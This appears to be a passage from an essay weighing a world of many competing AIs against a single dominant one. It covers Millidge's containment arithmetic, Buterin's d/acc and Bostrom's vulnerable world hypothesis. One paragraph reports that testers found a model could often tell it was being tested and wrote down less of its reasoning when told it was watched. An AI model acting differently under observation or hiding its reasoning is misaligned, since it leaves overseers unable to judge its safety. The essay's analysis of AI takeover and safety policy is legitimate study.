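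A small lead could still snowball, because whoever has more resources can usually grow faster. Millidge answers that in multiplayer strategy games, weaker players see the danger and combine against the leader. Suppose the leading AI controls 30% of all resources and three others control 25%, 25% and 20%. The leader can beat any one of them but not all three together. If its growth rate exceeds theirs by 0.1 a year, the others have about eight and a half years to form a coalition before it matches their combined resources. If the gap is 0.5, they have about 20 months. In the games Millidge describes, the survivors usually end up as two evenly matched blocs in permanent war, which weakens the case for balance, and Matolcsi doubts that such a balance could last. Millidge hopes that AIs might instead agree to share the universe in proportion to their power.

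### More attempts, and more chances to fail

Polytheism appeals to Millidge mainly because it would let people learn from mistakes. A single permanent AI would give its makers only the one critical try that Yudkowsky describes. Millidge thinks that researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 without having seen it or its predecessors, but a few years of trial and error produced methods that work pretty well. With many AIs, a flawed early one is replaced by better successors, and the others can restrain it, much as a society restrains its criminals.

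More AIs also mean more chances that one is dangerous. If there are N systems, each has a probability r of turning out dangerous, and the rest manage to contain a dangerous one with probability a, the chance of avoiding disaster is

(1 − r(1 − a))^N

Suppose each of 50 systems has a 2% chance (r) of being dangerous. The chance that every dangerous system is contained is about 60% if each one has a 50% chance (a) of being contained, and 99% if a is 99%. A single AI built without practice might carry a 20% risk, and the 50 systems would be safer than that if they could contain more than about 78% of the dangerous ones. If the single AI carried only a 2% risk, they would have to contain about 98% to match it. The formula treats failures as independent, but companies that copy each other's methods will probably share faults.

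Practice helps only if people can see the failures. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that testers found GPT-6 Astra could tell around half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The release is one of the many attempts Millidge describes, but nobody can be sure what anyone learned from it.

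### What plurality says about speed

Winning the race matters less in Millidge's second kind of world. A company that finishes some months behind the leader loses customers but can still influence the future. Safety work therefore sets a developer back less, and a careful developer has no reason to skip it to finish first.

Rodriguez argues that companies still race because every week that one holds back, its rivals can win over its customers, investors and best researchers. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones. A company can go bankrupt even if no AI ever takes over, so having many competing AIs weakens the argument for racing based on humanity's future but not the commercial one.

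Millidge also gives a reason to race that still holds on his own view. Anyone who fears a single winner should want a small gap between first and second, so a laboratory that can't win still does some good by staying close. But the leader can narrow the gap just as well by pausing. If it is six months ahead and pauses for four, its rivals end up two months behind without working any faster. So someone who wants many competing AIs could reasonably ask for a slowdown, as long as the leader slows first.

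In *Tom Davidson's Shortform*, Davidson considers what middle-sized countries should do if the United States is heading for total dominance. He first suggests that they demand a pause or slowdown, which he regards as a stopgap that America may refuse. He says they should also demand a superintelligence designed to refuse to crush other countries.

Millidge concedes that selection for expansion may still erode alignment under polytheism, as Hendrycks and Carlsmith feared. Even without that selection, AIs that keep learning from one another will drift, and almost any random change would take them further from human interests. He leaves this question open for later work. Having many separate attempts at alignment protects people from one bad design, but not from a gradual change in which designs are common.

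### Is a central authority just easier to picture?

Two examples illustrate the suspicion of Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI and whom Matolcsi's readers cited on this point. A government ban is easy to imagine because it has one main actor. The Alanya fishers' rota worked, but it is harder to come up with by thought alone. Millidge's remarks about fashion also fit this suspicion. Writers mostly expected a single winner when OpenAI was years ahead, and more of them now assume many AIs because several companies are close together.

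Ngo's point is a reason to search harder for decentralised remedies before giving up on them, but it isn't evidence that they exist, since an idea that is easy to imagine can still be correct. The failures of decentralised systems are also hard to picture, as Critch's story of automated companies with no villain shows. Ngo's point has no bearing on how fast AI should be developed, except that a slowdown would help anyone who wants time to invent unfamiliar institutions.

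### Buterin: speed up the defences

Vitalik Buterin's proposal, d/acc, recommends different speeds for different technologies. The "d" stands mainly for defensive, and also for decentralised, democratic and differential. Since 2023 he has asked people to accelerate inventions that help individuals and small groups protect themselves, such as secure software, protection against airborne disease and tools for checking information, and to be more selective about those that favour attackers. Where defence is easy, many independent powers can coexist without a ruler over them, a conclusion Assadi also reached about the Andaman Islanders.

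Buterin does not rule out slowing down. If liability law proved too weak, he would favour a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Suppose a new weapon will arrive in two years and the protection against it in three. Speeding up the protection by a year or delaying the weapon by a year would close the gap equally well, so someone who accepts the reasoning behind d/acc should use whichever is easier, and might well need both.

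*Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, a response to an interview with Buterin, supports his distrust of concentrated power. It argues that developers will be tempted to build an AI that follows their own instructions, partly because that is easier than giving it everybody's values, and that putting such an AI into today's power structures would be a huge risk even if alignment succeeded. It also warns that people who "don't like power enough" will quickly lose it to others, so an authority may not stay in the hands of the modest people who founded it.

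Defensive technology has two limits as a remedy. First, many tools help both defenders and attackers, since a model that finds flaws to fix can also find flaws to exploit. Second, a group that nobody can conquer may still shrink to almost nothing as a share of the world. d/acc doesn't prevent this outcome, which Bostrom counted as a disaster.

### The evidence that would decide

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some future technology will let a few people devastate civilisation unless governments become far better at preventing it. A comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes his view that the case for global governance is "roughly proportional" to the probability that this hypothesis is true. Hanson's, Millidge's and Buterin's arguments all depend on that probability being low, and evidence about attack and defence could change our estimate of it.

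In computer security, researchers could give attackers and defenders the same model and budget, have them work on real software, and measure how much the defenders must spend to stay safe. They should then repeat the test with the defenders using a model six months older, which is roughly the position of anyone who relies on open-weight models. If the defenders' costs fall as models improve, many AIs can coexist. The operating-system core seL4 offers some encouragement. Its designers proved mathematically that it keeps the parts of a system isolated, and it protected autonomous vehicles from expert attackers in an American military research programme. But even Anthropic, with ample money and staff, had thousands of weaknesses to fix, and hospitals and water companies will be slower to fix theirs.

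Time is the decisive factor in defending against engineered diseases. An infection that doubles every three days goes from 100 cases to 100 million in about 60 days. In 2020, nearly eleven months passed between the publication of the new coronavirus's genome and Britain's approval of the first fully tested vaccine. Even if AI made vaccine development five times faster, the outbreak would reach 100 million cases before a vaccine was ready, so defence would depend on masks, air filters and early detection already in place. Governments can test now how much such measures slow transmission in ordinary buildings.

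Defence doesn't always catch up with offence. Nobody has built a reliable defence against missiles, so peace has depended on threats of retaliation. Such threats work much less well against thousands of anonymous AI users than against a few identifiable states.

Attackers need an advantage in only one field. If defence had an independent 80% chance of winning in each of four fields, it would have about a 41% chance of winning in all four. A single loss might justify strictly controlling that technology but not everything else, as most countries already do with plutonium. If the technology were ordinary AI, running on chips that anyone could buy, the loss would become an argument for a general pause or a world authority.
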